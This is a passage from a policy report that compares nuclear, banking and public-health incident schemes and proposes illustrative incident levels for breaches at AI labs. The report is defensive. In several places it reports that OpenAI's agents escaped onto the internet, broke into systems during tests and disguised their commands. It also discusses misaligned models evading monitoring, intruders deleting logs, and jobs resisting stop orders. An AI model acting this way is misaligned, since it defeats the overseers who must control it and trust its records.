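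The NRC has changed its reporting deadlines with experience. In 1981 it had only two, one hour and 24 hours. In 1987 it added more events to the one-hour group and replaced the 24-hour notification with the log. After the attacks of September 2001 it asked sites to voluntarily report hostile acts within 15 minutes, and the 2023 rule made this a requirement.

A site needs both systems because they serve different people. Declaring an emergency class triggers measures to protect workers and nearby residents. The 15-minute security notice lets the NRC warn other nuclear sites and the Department of Homeland Security in case an attack is one of several. A failed cooling system can endanger the public without a security breach, and a site may have a serious gap in its defences for weeks before anyone is in immediate danger. An armed attack may require notification under both systems.

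AI labs have the same two needs. A flaw in software that several labs use might do little harm at the lab that finds it but still be urgent for the others to know about. A lab using a single scale would rate the discovery as minor and might not warn them.

In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed ending the written reports that follow 15-minute and 8-hour notifications. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The NRC argues that its own staff would go to the site after an attack and document what happened, and that a programme failure can wait for a routine inspection. The proposal responds to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, so it is weak evidence that the reports were useless. The NRC's argument also relies on government inspectors. AI labs have no comparable inspectors,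 and a written report may be the only account of an incident that outsiders ever see.

### How European banks count the damage

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It draws one main line, between major incidents, which firms must report to their supervisors, and all others. Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 sets the thresholds. An incident affecting critical services is major if someone has gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to a loss of data. Otherwise it is major if it meets at least two of these six criteria:

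| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | For example, more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet legal requirements |
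| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from clients |

Firms may estimate the number of clients when they cannot determine it. They must also look for related incidents, and all but the smallest firms must do this every month. Incidents with the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months and jointly meet the criteria, even if each was minor on its own.

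The nuclear scheme rightly does not add events together, because its classes set the immediate response, and two moderate problems do not necessarily call for an evacuation. Repeated small failures at a bank, however, suggest that nobody has fixed the cause. A rule that grouped repeated incidents might have led OpenAI to treat its agents' repeated escapes onto the internet as one unsolved problem.

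Most of DORA's numerical thresholds would suit an AI lab poorly, because copying a model's weights interrupts no service and, at first, affects no client. The clause on malicious access would cover an ordinary thief, but could miss a model that breaks in while trying to complete a task, as OpenAI's agents apparently did. A lab that adopted the clause would do better to apply it to any unauthorised access, regardless of motive.

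### Diseases that countries must always report

The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, have a simpler rule for the gravest diseases. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, without having to judge how serious the case is.

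For other events, including outbreaks of cholera or Ebola and diseases of unknown cause, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of the four answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO. For both kinds of event, it has 24 hours after the assessment to do so.

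The list removes discretion where governments have most reason to abuse it, because news of an outbreak can reduce a country's trade and tourism. An AI lab that lost its best model in a breach would face similar temptations. But a list can't cover events that nobody anticipated. Covid-19 was not on the list in December 2019, so officials had to rely on the four questions. The regulations also don't let the WHO fine a government that fails to report an outbreak.

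### What RAND concluded from seven American regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how to get companies to adopt and follow security standards. It draws on a review of seven American compliance regimes, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Because the study focuses on compliance, it offers only indirect evidence on how to grade incidents.

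Mitch and colleagues identify four elements a regime needs: an overseer with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and the means to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and more gaps in security remained. They also recommend matching the requirements to each firm's risk and capacity, and involving those affected in the design.

They sketch four options for AI. Congress could make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models and create a body in the Commerce Department to inspect labs, test their defences and penalise or suspend those that fall short. The government could impose standards only on developers that want federal business. The industry could certify its own members and publish the results. Or labs could continue to regulate themselves while sharing intelligence and expertise with the government.

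Mitch and colleagues expect the compulsory regime to bring the most security and the highest costs, and self-regulation to bring the least security and the lowest costs. These ratings are judgements, because none of the four options existed to measure. They do not pick one, because the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI is and how far market incentives already make labs careful. All the options except self-regulation include mandatory incident reporting, but the overseer could compare reports only if labs agreed on what counts as an incident and how to grade it.

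### When each design works

In all of these schemes, people set the criteria before an incident, when nobody has a particular event to play down. Someone then has to decide by a deadline, often before all the facts are known, and can correct the decision later. The nuclear and health rules also leave room for judgement, so that unforeseen events still get reported when they match no listed trigger.

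These designs work under different conditions. Emergency action levels need signs that staff can read within minutes and thresholds that engineers have linked to real danger. Nuclear plants can supply both because they have well-understood physics and decades of operating experience, and their staff practise classification in drills that count towards a performance score. AI labs have far fewer incidents to learn from, so their first triggers will partly be guesses and will need frequent revision. DORA's thresholds work when a firm can soon count or estimate the harm, which a lab could do for an outage but not for a stolen model that someone might misuse a year later. An always-notify list needs cases that staff can identify with confidence. Confirmed theft of weights would belong on such a list, but a suspicious data transfer would need a different rule.

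The nuclear scheme also depends on reliable instruments. NEI tells operators to verify a reading before acting on it, for example against a second instrument, in case the first is faulty. Since some of OpenAI's agents disguised which commands they ran, an AI lab needs a second source of evidence that the model under suspicion cannot alter.

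## Do levels built on protected and vital areas suit an AI lab?

Nuclear plants set some incident levels by which guarded area an attacker has reached, and an AI lab could likewise raise its incident level as an intruder gets closer to the machines that hold its model weights. This would work well for intruders who have to reach the machines in person, but badly for a login from another country or an AI model that already runs on those machines. Even at nuclear plants, the most severe class does not depend on location.

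### The three areas at a nuclear plant

The outermost area is the owner-controlled area, usually the land around the plant that the company owns or controls, although the definition is specific to each plant. The protected area lies inside it. *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Roundtree and Chalk, 2017) defines the protected area as an area enclosed by physical barriers, with controlled access. A barrier can be a solid wall or a fence at least eight feet high, including the barbed wire on top. Armed responders must be available inside the protected area at all times.

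Vital areas lie within the protected area and contain vital equipment. Under the NRC's security regulations, equipment is vital if its failure or destruction could endanger the public through radiation, or if the plant would need it to protect the public afterwards. The control room and the spent fuel pool are vital areas.

The vital area is therefore the only one of the three areas defined by what could go wrong inside it. The owner-controlled area is defined by who holds the land, and the protected area by where the barriers are.

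### How the triggers follow an attacker inward

The industry's security triggers mostly concern hostile action, which Roundtree and Chalk define as violent force used against a plant or its staff to destroy equipment, take hostages or intimidate the operator. Their definition excludes civil disobedience and crimes that are not part of a concerted attack. The Nuclear Energy Institute also excludes hunters' stray shots, fights between employees and the accidental crash of a small aircraft.

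The table shows the security triggers from the 2024 edition of the industry's guidance, the current one. The reasons come from the 2012 edition, which worded the Alert and Site Area Emergency triggers the same way as the 2024 edition.

| Class | Security trigger | Why it warrants this class |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | A confirmed security condition or threat, wherever it arises | The site may need to prepare |
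| Alert | Hostile action in the owner-controlled area, or a threatened air attack within 30 minutes | The attackers could go on to the protected area, or an aircraft could hit the plant |
| Site Area Emergency | Hostile action in the protected area | The attackers could damage plant equipment |
| General Emergency | No separate security trigger | Other triggers cover the consequences of an attack |

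A plant declares a Site Area Emergency before the attackers have damaged anything. This gets outside authorities ready to protect the public in case the attack disables several safety functions, which the institute considers unlikely.

None of these triggers mentions a vital area, so attackers who break through the fence do not raise the class merely by entering the control room. The plant declares a General Emergency when it has evidence of the attack's effects, such as a high projected radiation dose, failing barriers around the fuel or a prolonged loss of water from the spent fuel pool. The manager in charge can also declare one on judgement.

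The 2012 edition did have a security trigger for a General Emergency, which applied when hostile action caused the staff to lose physical control of the plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute deleted it in 2024. By then, plants had completed a first round of drills that simulated armed attacks, and the overlapping triggers had confused decision-makers. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)* explains that several other triggers covered the same situations and were more likely to produce a prompt, correct declaration. Plants could drop the trigger only if they kept the others. Compliance with NRC guides is voluntary, so some plants may still use the old version.

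### Why distance indicates danger at a reactor

A reactor and most of the equipment that keeps it safe cannot move. Violent attackers on the ground have to cross the site to reach them, and each barrier slows the attackers down. Staff can roughly estimate how much time remains from the attackers' position.

The NRC makes this link to time explicit in its terms for aircraft threats. According to Roundtree and Chalk, a large aircraft heading for a plant is an "informational" threat if it is more than 30 minutes away, a "probable" threat if it is between five and 30 minutes away, and an "imminent" threat within five minutes if a change in altitude also lines it up with the site.

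A hazard's location is a weaker sign of danger when the hazard has no target. Under the 2012 guidance, a tornado striking the protected area was enough to declare an Unusual Event. The Nuclear Energy Institute removed this trigger in 2024, reasoning that "absent a consequence, there is no potential degradation of plant safety". If a tornado cuts off the plant's outside power, the loss of power triggers the declaration instead. An armed group in the protected area still triggers a Site Area Emergency before it causes any damage, presumably because attackers intend to go further. The institute kept some location-based triggers for other hazards, such as a fire in the protected area that burns for more than an hour or requires outside firefighters to put out.

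Area-based levels would work at an AI lab only under the same two conditions. Attackers would have to pass through the areas in order, and they would have to do so slowly enough for the lab to act.

### How sites with smaller hazards are graded

When classifying an attack, regulators and the industry consider how much harm the site could do as well as where the attack happens, so attacks inside protected areas at two different sites can rank differently.

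Spent fuel stores are the clearest example. Some plants keep old fuel in a separate store with its own fenced protected area. An attack inside that fence is only an Alert, while an attack inside the main plant's fence is a Site Area Emergency. According to an NRC analysis cited by the Nuclear Energy Institute, even the worst accident considered at such a store would give a member of the public outside the site no more than 1 rem of radiation, the lowest dose at which the EPA advises protecting the public. Closed plants and fuel factories can also use fewer classes.

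An Alert doesn't always bring the same response, either. In the 2012 guidance, the institute noted that when a spent fuel store with its own emergency plan declares an Alert, outside authorities are expected to respond roughly as they would to an Unusual Event at an operating plant, and might only need to help if asked. The same problem could arise if two AI labs both used a "Level 3" but one trained far more dangerous models. An outside agency would need to know what the level meant at each lab.

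The NRC decides case by case how far its emergency-planning rules apply to research reactors, because their hazards differ from those of a power plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute excluded small modular reactors from its 2012 guidance because they differ too much from large plants in design and operation, including in how much radioactive material an accident could release.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) must cover a still wider range of sites, including laboratories and weapons plants. DOE's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2024) requires sites to recognise and categorise emergencies, and to classify them "as necessary". Staff can therefore call something an emergency without rating its severity. The updated order, DOE's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026), requires sites to identify their hazardous materials and plan for emergencies involving them. Ordinary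 fires and chemical spills fall under general federal safety rules. The department handles security lapses separately, as "incidents of security concern".

At these sites, the amount and type of hazardous material limit how high the incident scale goes. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be what its most capable models could do in the wrong hands. A developer of weak models could sensibly have fewer levels than a frontier lab, even with the same physical barriers.

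### The zones in the SL5 draft standard

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 is the most detailed public plan for dividing an AI lab into areas. Thiergart and colleagues based its physical requirements on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for building rooms where people handle secret intelligence. No lab is known to have built the proposed design.

The draft defines two kinds of zone. Any system with network access to protected information, such as the weights of the most sensitive models, must be in a *Red Zone*. This is a fully enclosed space with shielding against stray radio signals, alarms on every entrance and double doors that control entry. Only specially vetted staff may enter without an escort, and they must always enter in pairs. A *Black Zone* has no network path to protected information but can be in the same building.

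The Red Zones house the SL5 network, which has no connection to outside networks. It can cover several data centres and offices in different cities, joined by encrypted links. The network contains the *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that are the only ones allowed to handle the most sensitive weights. Each enclave must be in a single building. It runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

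| Nuclear area | Closest match in the SL5 draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-controlled area | Fences and controlled areas around a Red Zone | A lab may rent space in a building and control none of the land |
| Protected area | Red Zone | Connected Red Zones can be in different cities |
| Vital area | Weight enclave | The enclave protects information, whereas a vital area protects equipment whose failure could endanger the public |

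These levels suit an AI lab better than they would suit most ordinary offices, because the draft sets physical boundaries according to network access. An employee who can reach protected information from a desk in San Francisco must sit in a Red Zone. But an intruder in that office could also reach a data centre in another state over the network, whereas getting past the fence at one nuclear plant does not let an intruder into another plant.

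Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips to decrypt weights only internally and to keep them secret even from the computer that houses the chip. If such chips existed, an intruder who controlled that computer would be physically inside the enclave but unable to read the weights, so being in the innermost area would not by itself amount to theft.

### An armed intruder in a data centre

Area-based levels suit this case best. The intruder has to pass the outer fence, the building and the Red Zone before reaching the enclave. Alarms can report each step, so a guard can raise the level without knowing what the intruder wants.

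The ICD 705 rules that the SL5 draft adopts require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material lies in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Waiting for a committee to declare a level would take too long, so the security shift supervisor should be able to raise the level alone. The nuclear triggers are already based on that supervisor's report.

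The level should not drop when an intruder leaves the building. The nuclear trigger applies if hostile action "is occurring or has occurred", and an AI lab has even more reason to include past action, because the intruder may have taken a storage drive or attached a device that will keep copying data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of current AI chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. Until staff have examined the machines, a lab should assume that anyone who handled them could have accessed anything on them.

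Even here, the room matters mainly because of what is in it. An intruder who enters an empty enclave, perhaps one still under construction, has reached the innermost area but gained nothing.

### Sabotage of power or cooling

Cooling is vital equipment at a reactor because the fuel can melt without it. If a data centre loses cooling, the machines overheat and shut down. The lab loses time and money, and the heat may damage expensive hardware, but the lab can usually resume from a checkpoint, and the overheating doesn't endanger the public.

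The SL5 zones treat this equipment very differently than a vital-area approach would. A cooling plant with no network path to the weights would by definition be in a Black Zone, however much the lab depended on it. This makes sense for keeping secrets, but it leaves a gap in protection against sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying that a lab worried about sabotage needs a different selection of the ICD 705 requirements from a lab worried only about theft.

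Attackers could also cause damage from outside every zone, for example at a substation several miles away or through the cooling system's control software. The nuclear scheme covers such attacks by setting the level regardless of where the damage occurred. The Nuclear Energy Institute classes the loss of all outside power for 15 minutes as an Unusual Event, whether a storm or a bomb caused it. An AI lab could likewise set the level according to which functions have stopped and which still work.

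A power cut should have a higher level if it also disables cameras, door locks or the systems that monitor a model, because the outage might be cover for something else. A lab could identify such power cuts from a list of what each power supply supports, but not from a map of the site.

### A remote login that reaches the weights

Suppose someone abroad uses a stolen password to log in to a system that can read model weights. No fence alarm sounds, because the attacker hasn't entered a guarded area. A scale based only on physical location would leave the incident at its lowest level, or miss it altogether, while the attacker was stealing the weights.

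It also would not clearly count as hostile action under the nuclear definition, which centres on violent force. The NRC defines a cyber attack separately. In Roundtree and Chalk's glossary, such an attack can start inside or outside the plant and need not involve malicious intent. The definition depends on whether the attack could harm the computers that support safety, security or emergency response. It would suit cases where AI agents break into a system while trying to complete a test.

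The NRC also divides a plant's computers into "defensive levels", some more secure than others, separated by physical and logical boundaries. A lab could similarly raise the incident level each time an intruder crossed a network boundary. This would work reasonably well against someone who had to break into one machine after another.

A scheme built on protected and vital areas would fail against a thief with the right credentials. An administrator's stolen account might lead straight from the outer network to the weights, and every step could look like normal work. The thief may also be able to do harm on reaching the weights, before defenders have time to respond. A cap on how fast data can leave an enclave would give defenders some of the time that distance provides at a reactor, but it would not stop an intruder from altering the weights or running the model in place.

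If a lab had built the SL5 design, nobody should be able to reach the weights by logging in from the internet. A login that did reach them would mean that several defences had failed, and would justify a very high level immediately. As far as public evidence shows, no lab separates its weights from the internet that fully today. At most labs, the same login may mean only that one password was stolen, so it is weaker evidence of wider failure, though the weights are in just as much danger.

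### A training run spread over rented sites

Suppose a lab trains one model in three data centres owned by other companies. None has an owner-controlled area in the nuclear sense, or at least not one that the lab controls. Each landlord employs the guards, keeps the door records and may rent the next room to another company. If a guard finds a broken lock, the lab can't start its incident plan until someone tells the lab.

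Thiergart and colleagues would require each enclave to be in one building, so large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. They concede that this might make training across several sites infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is for the sites to work separately and exchange updates by courier once a day. They also do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state's hackers, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. For now, a lab that spreads a training run over several cities sends valuable data through places outside any guarded area.

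The nuclear rule for outlying sites would also be wrong for copies of a model. An attack on a separate spent fuel store ranks below an attack on the plant because the store can do less harm. But if each data centre holds the complete weights, a thief needs only one of them and will probably choose the one with the weakest security, so the lab should give a breach the same level at all three sites. If each site holds only part of the model, a breach at one may be less serious, although the lab would need to find out whether the same attacker had reached the others.

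The lab needs contracts that require each landlord to report physical intrusions within minutes, preserve the evidence and carry out an agreed shutdown. It also needs a way to revoke a site's access to the run without waiting for the landlord. It does not need its own response team at every site. Even the nuclear industry has moved away from this, and in 2025 the NRC endorsed guidance for letting some emergency staff work remotely.

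### The case for and against area-based levels

The best argument for area-based levels is that they are quick to apply and hard to dispute, because a person is either inside the fence or not. Guards can use them without understanding machine learning or estimating the value of what an intruder might take, and police officers who arrive to help will understand them too. A manager who wants to avoid interrupting a training run can't easily argue that the intruder is somewhere else.

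If they run on a separate system, door sensors and cameras also provide evidence independent of the computers under suspicion, which would matter if a model or an intruder had tampered with the logs. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands in July 2026, but it would have been harder for them to hide someone carrying a server out of a building.

The best argument against these levels is that much of the danger at an AI lab comes from inside. An employee with permission to work on the weights passes every barrier legitimately. A model cannot run unless its weights are loaded into a machine, and in the SL5 design that machine is in a weight enclave, so a misaligned model would start in the innermost area. A rule that raised the level whenever a suspect reached the enclave would apply all the time, so staff would learn nothing from it.

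The experiments that such a model designs would run in restricted environments outside the enclave. The important warning sign might therefore be activity moving from the enclave to the research network and then to the internet. On a scale copied from a reactor, each of these steps would count as a move away from danger.

The case against basing a frontier lab's overall scale on protected and vital areas is stronger than the case for it, because the known breaches have all come through networks. Physical areas are still worth keeping as one source of triggers. An intruder at the door of an enclave should raise the level automatically, but a lab should not assume the level is low just because there is no intruder.

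### Grading by asset reached and control lost

A more suitable scale would start with two questions: what can the intruder, insider or model now read, change or stop, and what can the responsible staff no longer reliably direct or shut down? The table applies both questions to the four cases as an illustration rather than an established method.

| Case | Area entered | Asset reached | Control lost |
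|---|---|---|---|
| Armed intruder at the servers | Innermost | The weights, unless the hardware keeps them unreadable | Physical control of those machines |
| Sabotage of power or cooling | An outer area, or none | Compute, but not the weights | The ability to keep the run going |
| Remote login | None | The weights | At least one account, and perhaps the systems it manages |
| Break-in at one of three rented sites | The landlord's building | Whatever the site holds, possibly a full copy of the weights | Depends on whether the lab can cut off the site itself |

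The remote login now ranks near the armed intruder, as it should, and well above the failed cooling system. The table also shows why a lab needs both questions. In the cooling case nobody has gained access to a secret, but the lab has lost some control over its compute.

The nuclear industry already uses a version of the second question. If staff have to leave the control room and run the plant from other panels, the plant declares an Alert. Under the 2012 guidance, this rose to a Site Area Emergency if they could not regain control of a key safety function within a set number of minutes. For operating reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute replaced that test in 2024 with more specific signs, such as being unable to confirm that the reactor has shut down. Operators would already be watching for these signs, so they could decide faster and more accurately.

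A lab should expect to make the same change. "Loss of control" is too vague to be a trigger on its own. Staff can more easily check whether a job stopped when they ordered it to, whether a cancelled password still works, or whether a machine is running unapproved software.

Grading by asset has its own serious weakness, because engineers may need days to establish what an account has touched, whereas a guard can see at once where a person is standing. Engineers also need an accurate list of assets. In July 2026, OpenAI's first attempt to shut down a whole family of models missed a checkpoint. A cautious lab could assume at first that an intruder had reached everything the stolen account had permission to access, then lower the level as evidence came in.

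This rule would produce many severe alarms at a lab where hundreds of accounts could read the weights. Removing access from people who don't need it would be better than relaxing the rule, because it would reduce both the alarms and the number of accounts an attacker could steal to reach the weights.

An asset-based scale could also help an attacker, because a detailed list of triggers shows where the valuable assets are. Nuclear plants have this problem because their emergency plans are public. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggests that a public trigger can refer to a numbered security event and leave the description in a confidential plan. A lab could similarly publish what its levels mean and keep the names of its systems and the locations of its weights in a separate document for responders.

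## What would a set of incident levels for an AI lab look like?

No published proposal contains a complete set of incident levels for breaches inside an AI lab. Four contain useful parts of one, but they differ on what should start a response: a safety claim that no longer holds, a dangerous use of a released model, damage to a service, or the discovery that something odd has happened.

### Incidents as weakened safety claims

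In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that before releasing a model, developers work out what would count as an incident. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Each developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security in public use. Its broad claims would rest on narrower ones, which would rest on evidence such as test results. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims.

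Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept and alter the communications of critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that the model is helping someone carry out such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim no longer holds, so the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary.

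This definition spares staff a difficult judgement during an emergency. The OECD, by contrast, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Ortega points out that an on-call team without an expert on water systems may not know what could plausibly happen to a treatment plant. This definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

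However, a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could prevent this by reviewing each safety case before release. The proposal also sets no standard of proof for deciding that an event "weakens" a claim. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), which summarizes the same proposal, defines an incident as a situation that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim. An event can weaken an argument without coming close to invalidating it, so an on-call engineer would have to guess which standard applies.

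The proposal covers publicly released models, though Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally. The definition works better for the most severe incidents than for early warnings, and it has no levels in between. A confirmed theft of weights would weaken any claim that relies on a model's safeguards, because the thief can remove them, but an unexplained login has no effect on the claims until somebody learns what it was for.

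### Restricting a model that is already in use

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists five kinds of correction a developer can make when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down.

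The developer sets the triggers itself, after studying how its model could cause a catastrophe. In one example, the trigger is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to approved customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to an older model.

Companies need several corrections to choose from because they may hesitate to use the most drastic one. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that many other products rely on. A lab may similarly hesitate to stop a long training run, so its response plan also needs less drastic options.

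These corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model, so they don't affect a stolen copy. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that exfiltration is irreversible and suggest considering automatic responses to it where the threat and the threshold are clear. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press summarised their plan and argued that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed, actionable plans for incidents after release.

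### China's four levels of severity

In September 2025, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide has ten categories of incident, including tampering with models, and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). The level depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and how serious the business losses are, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

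The second of these tests could miss a theft of weights for the same reason that the European banking thresholds could. The first would work better for theft if a lab classed its weights as important data.

The guide divides emergency management into four phases. Providers first try to prevent incidents and prepare for them, then watch for early signs of trouble, respond when an incident occurs, and finally repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues trace these phases to China's general law on emergencies. An incident at any of the four severity levels could go through all of them.

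Zhang and colleagues' own proposal mainly concerns the first two phases. They want each developer to commit to specific safety measures that take effect when tests show a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. They compare this to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. Stealing a model's weights would not cross a threshold, because theft does not change what the model can do. But a lab could use the thresholds to decide which models' weights are important enough for the upper levels of its incident scale.

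A lab can also abandon commitments it made in advance. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A lab could weaken its incident triggers in the same way, so it should at least forbid changes to them while an incident is open.

### The first 72 hours

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) organises the response by time instead of severity. It is an early-stage proposal, posted on a forum in August to attract criticism. For the first six hours, the lab concentrates on preserving evidence, such as logs and the model versions involved, before anyone settles on an explanation. From six to 24 hours, the lab can reach a preliminary conclusion, but an independent evaluator must be able to examine the evidence and challenge that conclusion. On the second day, experts diagnose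 the problem and government officials decide what risks and costs society should accept. On the third day, public communication becomes part of containment, because rumours will spread without it.

The proposal's best idea is a record that separates what people saw from what they inferred, includes any disagreement among investigators, and identifies who made each decision and when. OpenAI's account of July 2026 leaves out some of this information, including who approved the restart of its tests.

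A clock cannot replace levels, though, because if weights are leaving the network in the first hour, somebody has to stop the transfer before investigators have finished preserving evidence. The post also doesn't define which events should start the clock, and only recommends that labs and governments agree on reporting thresholds beforehand.

### An illustrative ladder

The four incident levels in the following tables are this report's own illustration. No lab or regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tested them. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate model theft and compromised training, and these would be a sensible way to find faults in the levels.

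The first table lists a trigger for each kind of breach at each level. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers similar dangers: insiders, sabotage of a lab's own AI research, and exfiltration of weights.

| Level | Theft of weights | Sabotage by an insider | Loss of control of a model or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspected compromise | An account that can reach the weights logs in at a time or from a machine that no planned work explains | A training job runs code that nobody reviewed | An agent tries to reach a system that its task does not require |
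| 2. Confirmed intrusion, no critical asset reached | Somebody used the account without permission, but storage records show that they opened no weights | A person or agent deliberately bypassed a review, but only for code outside the training system | An agent has a password or network access that nobody gave it, but cannot control training or compute |
| 3. Confirmed access to a critical asset | An unauthorised user opened files containing weights | Somebody changed training code, data or a checkpoint without permission | An agent or intruder has administrator rights over the system that starts and stops jobs |
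| 4. Loss of control | Enough data to contain the weights left the lab without explanation, or a copy turned up elsewhere | Unauthorised changes continue after staff remove the suspect's access, or staff can find no checkpoint they trust | A model or job keeps running after an authorised person orders it to stop |

The critical assets are weights (including late checkpoints), training code and data, and the systems that control compute. The ladder handles algorithmic secrets badly. For example, the hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 would have caused only a Level 2 incident. A lab could add its most valuable research documents to the critical assets, but it would then have to accept more Level 3 incidents, because many employees read such documents every day.

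The second table shows who acts and how quickly. The time allowed runs from when the sign reaches the staff on duty, even if nobody has understood it yet. The deadlines are guesses based on the 15 minutes nuclear plants have and the 30 minutes in OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts.

| Level | Who may declare it | Deadline | Minimum response tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee | 30 minutes | Tier A, investigate: an analyst copies the logs to a separate system and may freeze the account |
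| 2 | Anyone on call in security or operations | 15 minutes | Tier B, contain: an incident lead isolates the affected machines, replaces passwords and looks for other intrusions |
| 3 | The security shift lead, or anyone on call if the lead does not answer within 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Tier C, halt: the incident lead blocks outgoing traffic, pauses the affected training runs and calls in executives, lawyers and outside investigators |
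| 4 | The same people as at Level 3, or an automatic alarm | 5 minutes | Tier D, emergency: staff shut down the affected systems, by cutting the power if necessary, and executives warn the government and other labs |

Nobody needs an executive's permission to declare an incident at any level. An executive may be asleep when the decision is needed, and one who must answer for the cost of a halted training run has a reason to wait for more evidence.

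The tiers set minimum powers and staffing, and the details of the response depend on the breach. If a thief has the weights, shutting down the lab's own copy achieves little, so staff would concentrate on removing the thief's access and warning others. In a sabotage case, investigators might carry out the Tier B response quietly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) has a separate three-class severity scale for loss of control, with its own containment measures.

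### Raising the level

Staff should declare Level 1 on suspicion, because the response costs little. Suspicion is strong enough to act on if the probability of a real breach, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a theft would do $100 million of damage, and acting early would prevent a tenth of this on average. A $400 check is then worthwhile if the chance of a theft is above 1 in 25,000, while a six-hour training halt that costs $250,000 requires a chance above 1 in 40. These figures are invented, and the true damage could be far higher, but they show why Level 1 needs much weaker evidence than Level 3.

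Many of these alarms will be false, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that "alert fatigue" leads people to stop paying attention. They recommend sorting alerts into real incidents, approved activities that look suspicious (such as security tests) and false alarms, then adjusting the monitoring to produce fewer alerts of the last two kinds. A lab should make these adjustments only after an incident is closed, so that they aren't used to dismiss it.

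Missing evidence should also raise the level. Staff handling a Level 1 or 2 incident should move it to Level 3 if, after 30 minutes, they still lack the records that would rule out access to a critical asset. Otherwise an intruder could keep the level low by deleting logs. Xiyue lists faulty or compromised logging among the possible reasons a model seems to have evaded monitoring, so a gap in the records may be part of the breach.

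This rule needs a limit, because logs often disappear for innocent reasons such as a full disk. If a gap could trigger Level 4, a saboteur could shut down a lab by deleting a few files. Level 4 should therefore require a positive sign, such as a large unexplained transfer or a job that keeps running after a stop command. With this limit, a theft might stay at Level 3 if the thief also erases the traffic records. The lab can reduce that risk by measuring outgoing data on separate equipment that ordinary administrators cannot alter.

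Silence from a person should not delay anything either. If the shift lead doesn't answer, authority passes to the next person on the list.

### Lowering the level

One person can raise the level, but lowering it should take two, including one from outside the affected team. They need positive evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed, and that evidence needs to come from a source the suspect could not have altered. An hour without new alarms is not enough, as OpenAI showed when it restarted its tests too early in July 2026.

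Medical research has a stricter version of this rule. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines or drugs after participants fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK to continue one of its trials.

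O'Brien and colleagues call this process cumbersome, and a lab that needed five regulators' permission to resume training might hesitate to pause at all. For Level 3, one reviewer from outside the team is probably enough. After Level 4, someone outside the company should examine the evidence before the lab restarts the affected systems. The people in charge should review the level at every change of shift so that it doesn't stay high out of inertia.

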